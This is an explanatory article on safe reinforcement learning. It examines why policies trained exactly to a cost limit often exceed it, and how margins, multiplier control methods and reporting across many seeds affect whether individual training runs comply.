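# Training to a tighter safety limit than the one required at deployment

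## What does it mean to train to a tighter limit than the one required?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Training on reward alone can encourage harmful actions. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for speed might learn to cut through a crowd. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore measure harm separately and train the system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the measured harm under a limit.

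A developer can train a system to a stricter safety limit than the one it must meet in use. Suppose a robot may go into service only if it averages at most 25 unsafe moves per episode, where an episode is one complete attempt at its task. The developer can train it to a limit of 20, leaving a margin of 5. The margin is useful because training runs with identical settings rarely produce equally safe robots, and some of those robots exceed the limit used in training.

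The limit of 25 comes from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. They used it for Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching fragile objects or entering dangerous areas. Each episode lasts 1,000 time steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the total. A limit of 25 therefore allows unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps, and a limit of 20 allows them on 2%. Neither number is special, and the paper describes the threshold as a setting that a human picks.

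The *cost* is a number that measures unsafe behavior in one episode, or in one response if the system is a language model; higher is worse. The *required limit* is the highest average cost allowed at deployment, here 25. The *training limit* is the one the training algorithm enforces, here 20, and the *margin* is the difference between the two limits, here 5. A *run* is one complete training of a model from one random *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's initial weights and the actions it tries during training. Runs that differ only in their seed still end at different costs, and that spread is the *run-to-run variation*. A *compliant run* is one whose final model has a true long-run average cost within the required limit. Nobody observes that average directly, so a developer estimates it from a finite number of test episodes.

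### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit, d. A policy, π, is the rule that chooses actions in each state; in practice it is a neural network. Write R(π) for the average total reward per episode under that policy and C(π) for the average total cost. The problem is then:

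maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

In the running example the developer needs C(π) ≤ 25 and gives the algorithm d = 20.

It would be simpler to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. The trouble, as Ray and colleagues point out, is that a designer cannot work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. With too small a penalty the system learns unsafe behavior, and with too large a one it may learn nothing at all. Lagrangian methods, a widely used family of algorithms, let training find the penalty. They replace the constrained problem with

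minimize over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of: R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on cost. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then it compares the average cost of recent episodes with the limit and adjusts λ. The adjustment, as OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, gives it, is

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − d))

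with η a small step size. The weight on cost rises while the model is over the limit, falls while it is under, and never goes below zero.

In a Lagrangian method, a margin only lowers the cost at which the pressure to reduce cost starts to ease. *Lagrangian Methods*, from another library, SafePO, starts λ at 0.001, sets η to 0.035 and d to 25, and uses an episode cost of 50 as its example. In the formula above, those values raise λ to 0.876 in one step, while d = 20 would raise it to 1.051. If a model's average cost is 23, λ drops by 0.07 with d = 25, and training shifts back toward reward. With d = 20, λ rises by 0.105, so the pressure to reduce cost keeps growing even though the model already satisfies the deployment requirement.

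Training of this kind moves a model toward the limit rather than a point safely below it, because behavior closer to the limit usually earns slightly more reward. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found on eight benchmark tasks that a looser limit consistently raised the achievable reward, except over small ranges in two tasks. They also stress that Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce a limit by design, so a trained model can end up on either side of it.

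### Three ways to meet a limit

"The model meets the limit" can refer to individual episodes, one model's average, or the average of several models. One of these can easily meet the limit while another does not.

When the requirement applies to individual episodes, no episode, or almost none, may have a total cost above 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of safety constraint, several of which are this strict. One requires the total cost of an episode to stay under the limit with probability 1, and another requires the same of the cost at every time step. A looser form, the chance constraint, allows a small stated probability of failure.

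The constrained problem above limits only one model's average cost over many episodes, so individual episodes can go well over the limit. A model that incurs a cost of 26 in three episodes out of four and nothing in the fourth has an average of 19.5. It satisfies even the training limit of 20, yet most of its episodes exceed 25. Another model might incur a cost of 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 110 in the tenth, for an average of 20. Whether either model is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. Averaging may well be reasonable for minor scrapes but not for injuries. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), who work on chemical plants, consider limits on averages inadequate for safety-critical engineering in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, because "very loosely speaking" they permit violations half the time. That figure is about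 right when costs are spread evenly around the limit, but it can be far off when they are skewed.

Averaging over runs is looser still. Suppose five runs produce models with average costs of 15, 18, 22, 30 and 35. The mean is 24, so a table that reports only the mean will show the method meeting the limit of 25, although two of the five models exceed it. All seven constraint forms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues apply to a single policy. The average over runs comes from how researchers report experiments. It is reasonable for their purpose, because they want to know how an algorithm tends to behave, and one run is weak evidence of that.

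A developer, however, deploys only one model. People affected by a model with a cost of 35 gain nothing from the existence of another with a cost of 15. The developer needs to know the chance that a given run is compliant, which the mean over runs does not give. In one of the navigation tasks that Spoor and colleagues tested with a required limit of 25, a Lagrangian method had an average cost of 24.85 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.39. A run one standard deviation above that average would have a cost of about 33. Results like this led them to ask whether practitioners should impose stricter limits during training.

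The gap shows up more directly when researchers publish both figures. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limited the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold to 2%, trained 30 runs per method, and reported the average over runs alongside the share of runs that complied. In a small grid world with icy tiles to avoid, one existing method had an average violation probability of 2.0%, right at the limit. Only 53% of its runs were at or below 2%. (Both figures describe the second half of training, not a final test of each finished model.)

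A partial remedy is to stop safe runs from cancelling out unsafe ones. In their summary scores, Ray and colleagues take each run's excess over the limit, counting any run below it as zero, and then average. A score of zero then means that every run complied, but a positive score could come from many runs slightly over the limit or one far over it.

### A margin on the cost or on the probability

The example so far puts the margin on an average cost. Where the requirement concerns how often something bad happens, there is a second place to put it. The *violation probability* is the chance that one episode or response of a given model exceeds the limit, and the constraint that Tangri and Calliess study has the form

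P(episode cost > ℓ) ≤ ε

where ℓ is the cost threshold and ε the permitted violation probability. If deployment requires that at most 2% of episodes cost more than 25, a developer can lower the threshold and train for at most 2% above 20. Or the developer can leave the threshold alone and train for at most 1% above 25.

Lowering the cost threshold ℓ and lowering the allowed probability of violation ε have different effects. Suppose a model's episodes cost either 5, when all goes well, or 60, when the robot gets stuck against an obstacle. Moving ℓ from 25 to 20 changes nothing, since no episode falls between the two, but moving ε from 2% to 1% halves the share of episodes in which the robot may get stuck. If nearly all episodes instead cost between 20 and 25, lowering ℓ turns almost every episode into a violation, while lowering ε may require no change. A cost margin therefore helps when violations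 exceed the limit only slightly, and a probability margin helps when they are rare and large.

A probability margin is also harder to enforce. If each episode scores 1 when it exceeds the threshold and 0 when it does not, the average score is the violation probability, so in principle a multiplier can hold it under d = 0.01 as it would any other average. But Tangri and Calliess show that the estimate becomes noisier, relative to its size, as violations become rarer. Its relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN), where p is the violation probability and N is the number of episodes in a batch. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, a model at 2% produces about 20 violations to learn from and a model at 1% about 10, so halving the permitted rate doubles the relative variance. Their method avoids much of this problem by using the mean and variance of the cost, to which every episode with a nonzero cost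 contributes.

The size of a margin also means little without knowing the spread it has to cover. In the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, a margin of 5 is about 0.6 standard deviations for the method that averaged 24.85. For another method, in a different task, the standard deviation over ten seeds was only 0.56, so the same margin would be nearly nine standard deviations if the spread stayed similar when the limit moved. That method averaged 25.52, just over the limit, so a far smaller margin might have been enough.

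### Backoffs and guard bands

Engineers used such margins long before anyone trained neural networks under constraints. In process control, the margin is called a *backoff*. If a plant must keep some quantity g at or below zero, the controller enforces g + b ≤ 0 instead, for some positive b. Petsagkourakis and colleagues look for the smallest backoff that achieves the required probability of staying safe, because a larger backoff reduces performance and one that is too large can leave no workable policy. Inspectors of finished goods use *guard bands*. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the tolerance limit, which an item's true value must respect, from a stricter acceptance limit on its measured value. The guard band is the interval between the two limits. Without it, an item that measures right at the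 tolerance limit has about a 50% chance of violating that limit. The default rule in the standard ISO 14253-1 sets the acceptance limit two standard uncertainties inside the tolerance limit, which keeps the chance that an accepted item is bad to at most 2.3% if the measured quantity follows a normal distribution. For example, if waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per liter and the measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.5, an inspector would accept readings up to 9.

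A guard band allows for mistakes in measuring an item that already exists, whereas a training margin allows for variation in how the item turns out. A developer could use both, training to a limit of 20 and then releasing the model only if its measured average is below, say, 23.

In reinforcement learning, the idea appears early, usually as protection against the algorithm's own approximations. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the CPO method, builds in a "factor of safety" by adding an extra amount to the cost while keeping the limit the same. If the addition averages 5 per episode, a limit of 25 on the inflated cost amounts to a limit of 20 on the original. Ray and colleagues left out this component when they ran CPO on Safety Gym, and CPO failed to fully satisfy the constraints in nearly every environment. They blamed approximation errors and noted that the environments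 were probably harder than those in earlier tests, so the result does not show how much the missing margin mattered.

Theorists have used margins to prove that violations can be reduced to zero. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) requires some quantity to be at least b, and tightens this constraint to b + δ. The δ cancels an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T training iterations, and it must be smaller than the slack in the original problem. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens its constraint by a tunable amount, κ, for the same purpose, and neither margin is meant to cover differences between seeds.

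The effect of a tighter limit also depends on the training algorithm. *AutoCost* (2023) aimed for zero violations, found that costs oscillated around the limit, and tried setting the limit below zero. CPO came close to zero violations with a training limit of −0.1. With a limit of −1.0, it reached zero but lost significant reward, because its updates then took only the constraint into account. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a common reinforcement learning algorithm with the multiplier described above, behaved the same as it had with a limit of zero.

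## Why does a model trained exactly to the limit often end up over it?

Even when a training algorithm enforces a cost limit of 25 as intended, about half of the models it produces can exceed that limit. Maximizing reward pushes the cost of each run up to the limit, and whether the run stops above or below it is a matter of chance. Errors in estimating the cost and delays in adjusting the multiplier can increase the share of models over the limit.

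### The best permitted policy lies on the limit

Safety and reward conflict when the policy with the highest reward breaks the limit. In that case, the best permitted policy has an average cost C(π) equal to the limit d. Suppose the limit is 25, a cautious policy has an average cost of 20 and an average reward of 100, and a reckless one has a cost of 60 and a reward of 140. If a robot picks between them at random before each episode and follows the reckless policy one time in eight, its average cost is 25 and its average reward is 105. This mixture stays within the limit and earns more than the cautious policy. Any policy whose cost is below the limit can be improved in the same way, so none of them is the best one permitted.

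A real training run may never reach that optimum, but the multiplier still drives it to the same cost, because λ stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit or λ has fallen to zero.

Costs do gather near the limit in practice. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on HASARD, a benchmark in which simulated agents act on first-person images, with a cost limit of 5 or 50 depending on the task. One method, PPOPID, has a multiplier that responds faster than the ordinary one. Its average cost ended within 5% of the limit in 16 of 18 settings. It was over the limit in nine settings and under it in the other nine.

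A policy whose cost is at the limit isn't necessarily a good one, though. At the easiest level of Armament Burden, a HASARD task, PPOPID earned a reward of 8.99 at a cost of 49.79, while the method Yu and colleagues propose earned 19.46 at a cost of 12.80. Even training with no constraint earned only 9.68, so PPOPID was trading safety for reward among mediocre policies.

Now suppose that final costs follow a normal distribution centered on the training limit, t, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 3. The share of runs over the required limit of 25 is

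1 − Φ((25 − t) / 3)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With t = 25 the share is 50%, and it would be 50% for any other standard deviation too. A developer who trained five models would have a 1 in 32 chance that all five complied. With t = 20, the required limit is 1.67 standard deviations above the center, and about 5% of runs exceed it. A training limit of 22 leaves 16% of runs over, and one of 18 leaves 1%.

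The calculation assumes that costs center on the training limit, spread evenly around it, and keep the same spread when the limit changes. Real results don't fit these assumptions neatly. Yu and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run under a speed restriction, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per task. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 22.46 on the Ant robot, with a standard deviation of 4.82, and 28.02 on the Swimmer, with a standard deviation of 4.09. On the Hopper it averaged 13.96, with a standard deviation of 19.33. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means a few runs had much higher costs than the rest, and a normal distribution describes them badly. Even where a normal distribution fits, a margin of 5 would leave 15% of runs over the limit if the standard deviation were 4.82.

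### Selection favors underestimated costs

A developer who picks the safest-looking of several models is partly selecting for lucky measurement error. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains more generally why anyone who chooses the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the limit is 25 and a run saves five checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, each with a true average cost of 26. The developer tests each one on 100 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, each measured average has a standard error of 2. Any one checkpoint then has a 31% chance of measuring 25 or less, but there is an 84% chance that at least one of the five will. The lowest of the five measurements is 23.7 on average, so if the developer releases that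 checkpoint, it will appear on average to be 1.3 under the limit when it is actually 1 over.

The curse is weaker when the options truly differ. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their article replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. If the checkpoints' true costs vary around 26 with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest measurement averages 22.7 and the true cost of that checkpoint averages 24.4. On average, the selected checkpoint is therefore better than the others, but still worse than its measurement suggests.

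Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and moves it further when the measurement is noisier. In this example the true costs and the measurement errors vary equally, so the corrected estimate is halfway between the expected value, 26, and the measurement. The result, 24.4, is right on average. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes would also remove the bias.

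A similar selection happens during training. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the cost that will follow from an action. While λ is above zero, training moves the policy toward actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by mistake. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that these mistakes spread because a critic learns partly from its own predictions about later steps, so one underestimate becomes the target for others. The problem is worse in off-policy methods, which reuse experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy. SAC-Lag, a simple method of this kind, severely underestimated costs and did poorly at keeping to the limit. The paper's remedy is to train on an upper confidence bound for the cost instead of the estimate.

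Unlike random variation, bias moves the center of all the runs. On-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's experience, can compare the limit with the measured cost of whole episodes. Off-policy methods compare it with the critic's estimate (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*). If that estimate is too low by 4, runs trained to a limit of 25 will center on 29. With a standard deviation of 3, 91% of them will end over the limit. Training to 20 would still leave 37% of runs over the limit of 25, rather than the 5% calculated earlier.

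Li and colleagues observed this kind of bias in navigation tasks where costs are rare. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost, and the models exceeded the limit both in training and in tests. They conclude that underestimation is "the major bottleneck" for such tasks, a bigger problem than how the agent explores. Their method, COX-Q, uses five critics that each predict a range of possible future costs. In tasks where a robot must stay under a speed limit, COX-Q discards the lowest predictions. Test costs soon fell to nearly zero in these tasks, so the correction had in effect added a large margin that nobody had chosen. In the navigation tasks, discarding predictions hindered learning, so Li and colleagues used a pessimistic cost estimate instead, and the bias faded to about zero during training.

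Li and colleagues also tested COX-Q in a driving simulator, with one training run per method. At an intersection, it collided in 12 of 2,000 test episodes, compared with 33 for a version of SAC-Lag. Each collision or departure from the road counted as a cost of 10, and the limit was an average cost of 0.01 per episode. COX-Q also left the road twice, which brought its average to 0.07, seven times the limit. This was a harder test than most because they had set the limit close to zero to push costs as low as possible.

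### The multiplier reacts late

Even with perfect estimates, the cost may swing back and forth across the limit during training, so the final model's cost can depend on when training stops. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace these swings to the rule for updating λ. The ordinary rule adds up past violations, a method control engineers call integral control.

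Suppose the cost rises above the limit of 25 while the multiplier λ is low. Many updates pass before λ is large enough to bring the cost down. λ keeps rising until the cost is back at 25, so it peaks at that point and pushes the cost well below the limit. λ falls while the cost is below 25, and by the time the cost returns to 25, λ is too low to stop it from rising past the limit again. λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons.

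For a simplified case, in which the cost must equal the limit and updates are continuous, they write the motion as

x″ + A x′ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0

Here x stands for the model's parameters, g(x) for the excess of cost over the limit, ∇g(x) for the direction in which that excess grows fastest, and α for the speed of the multiplier's updates. The equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost back to the limit, and the matrix A acts as friction. With too little friction, the parameters overshoot.

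If a run's cost moves in a smooth wave between 19 and 31, it is over the limit of 25 half of the time, so a developer who stops at an arbitrary moment has a 50% chance of getting a compliant model. Centering the same wave on 20 reduces the time over the limit to 19%. A margin larger than 6 would make every stopping point safe. If the variation were normally distributed, no margin could guarantee this, because a normal distribution has no upper bound.

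The delay may also keep the average cost above the limit. In the HASARD results, PPO-Lagrangian's average was over the limit in 15 of 18 settings, compared with nine for PPOPID. A likely reason is that the model keeps learning new ways to earn reward at a higher cost, and the multiplier adjusts too slowly to keep up.

Increasing the step size for λ shrinks the swings and eventually removes them. But λ then jumps between extremes, and Stooke and colleagues found that the model earned less reward.

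### Reducing the variation instead

A developer can also try to make the runs more alike, so that they need less of a margin. Stooke and colleagues do this by adding two terms to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Δ is the current excess of cost over the limit, and I is the running sum of past excesses, never allowed below zero. ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The developer sets the weights K_P, K_I and K_D. The rule is called PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. With K_P and K_D at zero, it is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

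The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and adds damping to the equation above. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before any violation. Suppose the cost goes from 20 to 24 under a limit of 25, with no past violations. The ordinary rule keeps λ at 0. With K_P and K_D both at 0.1, the PID rule sets it to 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = 0.3.

In the four Safety Gym tasks that Stooke and colleagues studied in most detail, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of step sizes. OmniSafe's *Case Study* likewise found that PID control "markedly reduces" the most extreme violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the improvement by combining four common learning algorithms with the ordinary multiplier, with PID control, and with its own rule, ADRC.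 ADRC estimates the disturbances that push the cost off course and cancels them, and it tightens the limit gradually early in training. The table gives the percentage of training during which the cost was over the limit.

| Algorithm | CarPush: ordinary | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: ordinary | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.5 | 62.4 | 42.2 | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
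| TRPO | 54.9 | 44.8 | 29.1 | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG | 65.5 | 52.4 | 47.4 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| TD3 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 40.6 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

PID control cut the violation rate by at most 15 percentage points, and in one case the rate rose slightly. ADRC did better in every case, but on RacecarGoal it barely helped the two off-policy algorithms, DDPG and TD3. It also needs some tuning, since changing one ADRC setting from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate of PPO on RacecarGoal from 20% to 70%.

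These percentages describe training, but a developer cares more about the finished model. On the Swimmer task, Zhang and colleagues found that final policies trained with PID control had average costs of about 21 and 22 and violation rates of 38% and 28%. With ADRC, the violation rates fell to 12% and 14%, but the average costs also fell, to about 19 and 17, so some of the improvement came from running further below the limit rather than from steadier control.

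*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car must reach a goal, PID control lowered the average cost per episode from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83.

Another approach is to start penalizing cost before the model reaches the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called IP3O. Let x be the excess of cost over the limit, negative when the model is within it. IP3O subtracts from the objective a weight, η, times

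x if x ≥ 0, and α × (exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Above the limit, each extra unit of cost adds η to the penalty. Below the limit it adds η × exp(x/α), which fades as the model gets safer. (These are not the η and α of the multiplier updates.)

This penalty creates a margin below the limit. Training settles where one more unit of cost would gain as much reward as it adds in penalty. If a unit of cost is worth λ in reward, with λ smaller than η, that point is α × ln(η/λ) below the limit. Hazra and colleagues set η to 20. If λ is 1, their α settings of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 give margins of about 0.3, 1.5 and 3. They offer a proof that a large enough η leaves the solution of the original problem unchanged, but this seems to conflict with the calculation above. They also acknowledge elsewhere that the penalty still acts inside the limit and reduces reward somewhat.

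The experiments fit the idea of a small built-in margin. With a limit of 25, IP3O had the lowest violations of all the methods tested in two of three groups of tasks, where α was 0.5 or 1.0. In the third group, where α was 0.1, it was slightly behind the best method. On two running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased reward but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 made little further difference to safety.

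Yu and colleagues' method, SDLA, also starts penalizing cost before it reaches the limit. It adds the average cost of recent episodes to a second average that gives high-reward episodes more weight, and λ becomes positive once the sum exceeds the limit. If all episodes cost the same, that happens at half the limit, or 12.5 under a limit of 25. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, SDLA reduced the share of training updates over the limit from 38.7% to 6.7% on the Ant robot and from 41.7% to 13.0% on the Walker2d robot. On the Ant, the final cost averaged 19.73 instead of 22.46, its standard deviation across runs fell from 4.82 to 2.46, and the reward was almost the same. On the HalfCheetah robot, however, the standard deviation rose from 2.87 to 6.18.

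Even when final costs vary little between runs, most runs can exceed the limit if the average is too high. Yu and colleagues also tested a simpler version of SDLA that begins its penalty at a fixed point. On the Ant, its final costs had a standard deviation of only 0.37 but averaged 25.47 against a limit of 25, so most of its runs were probably just over the limit. If costs are normally distributed, runs with that standard deviation must average 24.4 for 95% of them to stay within the limit. With PPO-Lagrangian's standard deviation of 4.82, they must average 17.1.

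## In safe reinforcement learning, how often does a compliant average hide runs that break the limit?

An average that meets the limit often includes runs that break it. Tangri and Calliess trained 30 runs for each combination of method and task, and allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed a cost limit. When a method's average violation probability was 2% or less, 17% of its runs were still above 2%. Few other researchers count compliant runs, and most train between three and ten seeds, which is too few to rule out a high failure rate.

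### Thirty runs per method

The experiment used three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a robot must reach a target without entering hazardous areas. IcyLake is the grid world described earlier, where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost. The cost limits per episode were 150 for EcoAnt, 100 for PointGoal and 5.5 for IcyLake.

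Four methods targeted a violation rate of at most 2%. CPO counted each violation as a cost of 1 and limited the average. CPPO and CVaR-CPO limited the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Canary, the method that Tangri and Calliess propose, uses Cantelli's inequality to bound the violation probability from only the mean and variance of the cost. A fifth method, PPO, ignored cost and exceeded the limit in 31% to 69% of episodes, depending on the task.

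The paper gives a standard error for each average. Multiplying it by the square root of 30, about 5.5, gives the standard deviation between seeds. The standard errors are rounded, so the smaller standard deviations in this table are approximate.

| Task | Method | Average violation probability (%) | Spread between seeds (percentage points) | Compliant runs (of 30) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
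| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2 | under 0.3 | 30 | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0 | under 0.3 | 0 | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1 | 0.5 | 26 | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5 | 5.5 | 14 | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5 | 0.5 | 26 | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6 | 3.8 | 26 | 0.67 |
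| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0 | 1.1 | 16 | 0.93 |

Five of the 12 combinations have an average of 2% or less, but only one of them, Canary on EcoAnt, complied in all 30 runs. The other four had 4, 4, 4 and 14 runs over the limit, so 26 of the 150 runs (17%) exceeded it. The share is 10% without CVaR-CPO on IcyLake, whose average is right at the limit.

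On IcyLake, 14 of 30 CVaR-CPO runs ended over the limit, close to the half that the earlier calculation predicts for runs centered on it. The spread was 1.1 points, so most of those 14 were probably not far over.

Canary had fewer failures on IcyLake, but some must have been much worse, because its spread of 3.8 points is more than twice its average and a violation probability cannot be negative. If the four noncompliant runs were equally bad, each exceeded the cost limit in about 11% of episodes. If one run accounts for nearly all of the spread, that run exceeded it in about 22%. Either way, at least one run had roughly five times the permitted violation rate or more, even though the average was below that rate. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put 46% of runs over the permitted rate, but only 13% were.

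An average above the limit can also hide runs that comply. CPPO's violation rate on PointGoal averaged 4.5%, more than twice the permitted rate, yet 14 of its 30 runs complied. A developer who tested each of these models properly could have found several to release. On IcyLake, however, CPPO had no compliant runs. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings, and all of them ended with violation probabilities between 32% and 37%.

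All of Canary's runs on EcoAnt complied, but it earned a reward of only 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for unconstrained PPO. CPO's runs were all clustered close to 3%, so training it to a stricter rate, such as 1%, might have made most of them compliant at a higher reward than Canary's. Tangri and Calliess did not test this. Canary in effect has a large margin built in, because Cantelli's inequality has to allow for the worst possible distribution of costs, while CPO had no margin. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had as many compliant runs as Canary and earned more reward, but its reward varied so much between seeds that the difference may be due to chance.

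Because these figures are averages over the second half of training, a run counted as compliant could still have produced a final model over the limit. The paper also measures how much the violation probability drifted within a run. It splits the second half of training into 12 blocks and subtracts the variation expected from the limited number of episodes in each. For CVaR-CPO on IcyLake, the remaining standard deviation was 0.75 percentage points. If that drift is normally distributed, a run that averages 1.8% is above 2% about 40% of the time.

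### What benchmarks usually report

Most papers on safe reinforcement learning report an average cost over a few seeds. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for training under disturbances, typically uses three to five seeds to balance computation against rigor.

An average over only a few runs may not describe any of them. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained agents to approach the center of a circle while staying out of a forbidden zone, with a cost limit of 5. On one version of the task, the WCSAC method had an average cost of 3.49 over three runs with different random seeds. In some runs the agent ignored the forbidden zone, while the other runs had zero cost. If two of the runs had zero cost, the third had a cost of about 10.5, about twice the limit. The paper's text mentions this split, but its results table gives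 only the averages.

Safety Gym, the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, measures the final model's average cost and the cost per step over the whole of training. The second matters when training itself can do harm, but neither gives the share of runs that comply. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares algorithms using ten rounds of evaluation and three seeds, with a cost limit of 25. The main table divides each average cost by the limit and marks whether the result complies, but doesn't show the spread. One algorithm was marked compliant with a score of 0.99 on a navigation task, while another scored 1.01 on a running task and was marked non-compliant. These scores differ by half a unit of cost, far less than the spread between seeds in most of the experiments described so far.

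Differences in code can also determine whether a method seems to comply. Ji and colleagues compared their version of PPO-Lagrangian with an older one on PointGoal. Theirs reached 1.50 times the limit, and the older one 0.77 times. With three seeds and no reported spread, it is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the code rather than luck.

They also average over tasks, and write that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the running tasks. This holds for the average over all six tasks, but TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, had 2.38 times the permitted cost with the humanoid robot. Its low costs with other robots brought its overall average down to 0.98 times the limit.

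Showing the complete distribution of costs would be more informative. OmniSafe's case study takes the costs of all training episodes from five seeds, but removes points more than three standard deviations from the mean before plotting them. This would remove about 0.3% of episodes if costs were normally distributed. But episode costs are often skewed, in which case the filter mainly removes the episodes with the highest costs.

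Suppose 98% of episodes cost 10 and 2% cost 200. The mean is 13.8 and the standard deviation is 26.6, so the filter removes everything above 93.6, including every episode that cost 200, and the method seems never to exceed a limit of 25. When episodes have only two possible costs, the filter removes the higher one whenever it occurs in fewer than 10% of episodes, however high it is. The case study's finding that PID control reduces extreme violations is therefore based on data that exclude some of the most extreme episodes.

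If all five runs have the same number of episodes, each makes up 20% of the data. The filter cannot remove an entire bad run, because at most 10% of any distribution can be more than three standard deviations above its mean. But the plot combines the episodes of all the runs, so it doesn't show whether one run caused most of the violations or all five contributed equally.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a more thorough benchmark in *CRAX*. It runs its simulations on graphics processors, which makes extra seeds quick to run. They trained ten seeds for each method and tested every final model on 128 episodes, again with a limit of 25. Their summary table gives PPO-Lagrangian a safety score of 96%, which is the share of task settings in which its average cost was under the limit, not the share of runs that complied.

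They also trained 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task to see how quickly the averages become reliable. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. A few seeds can also make an average look more precise than it is. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

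A confidence interval for the mean, though, describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual runs. On three of the harder tasks, the interval with ten seeds still extended about 30% of the mean in each direction. For a method with an average cost of 20, the interval would be 14 to 26, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 9. If the costs were normally distributed, nearly 30% of runs would then exceed the limit of 25. With 1,000 seeds, the interval would be very narrow, but nearly 30% of runs would still exceed the limit, because adding seeds doesn't make the runs more alike.

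Several other recent papers, including *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also label an agent safe when its average cost is within the limit. The second paper checks its results by increasing the number of seeds from three to six and comparing the averages, which might barely change even if one of the new runs broke the limit.

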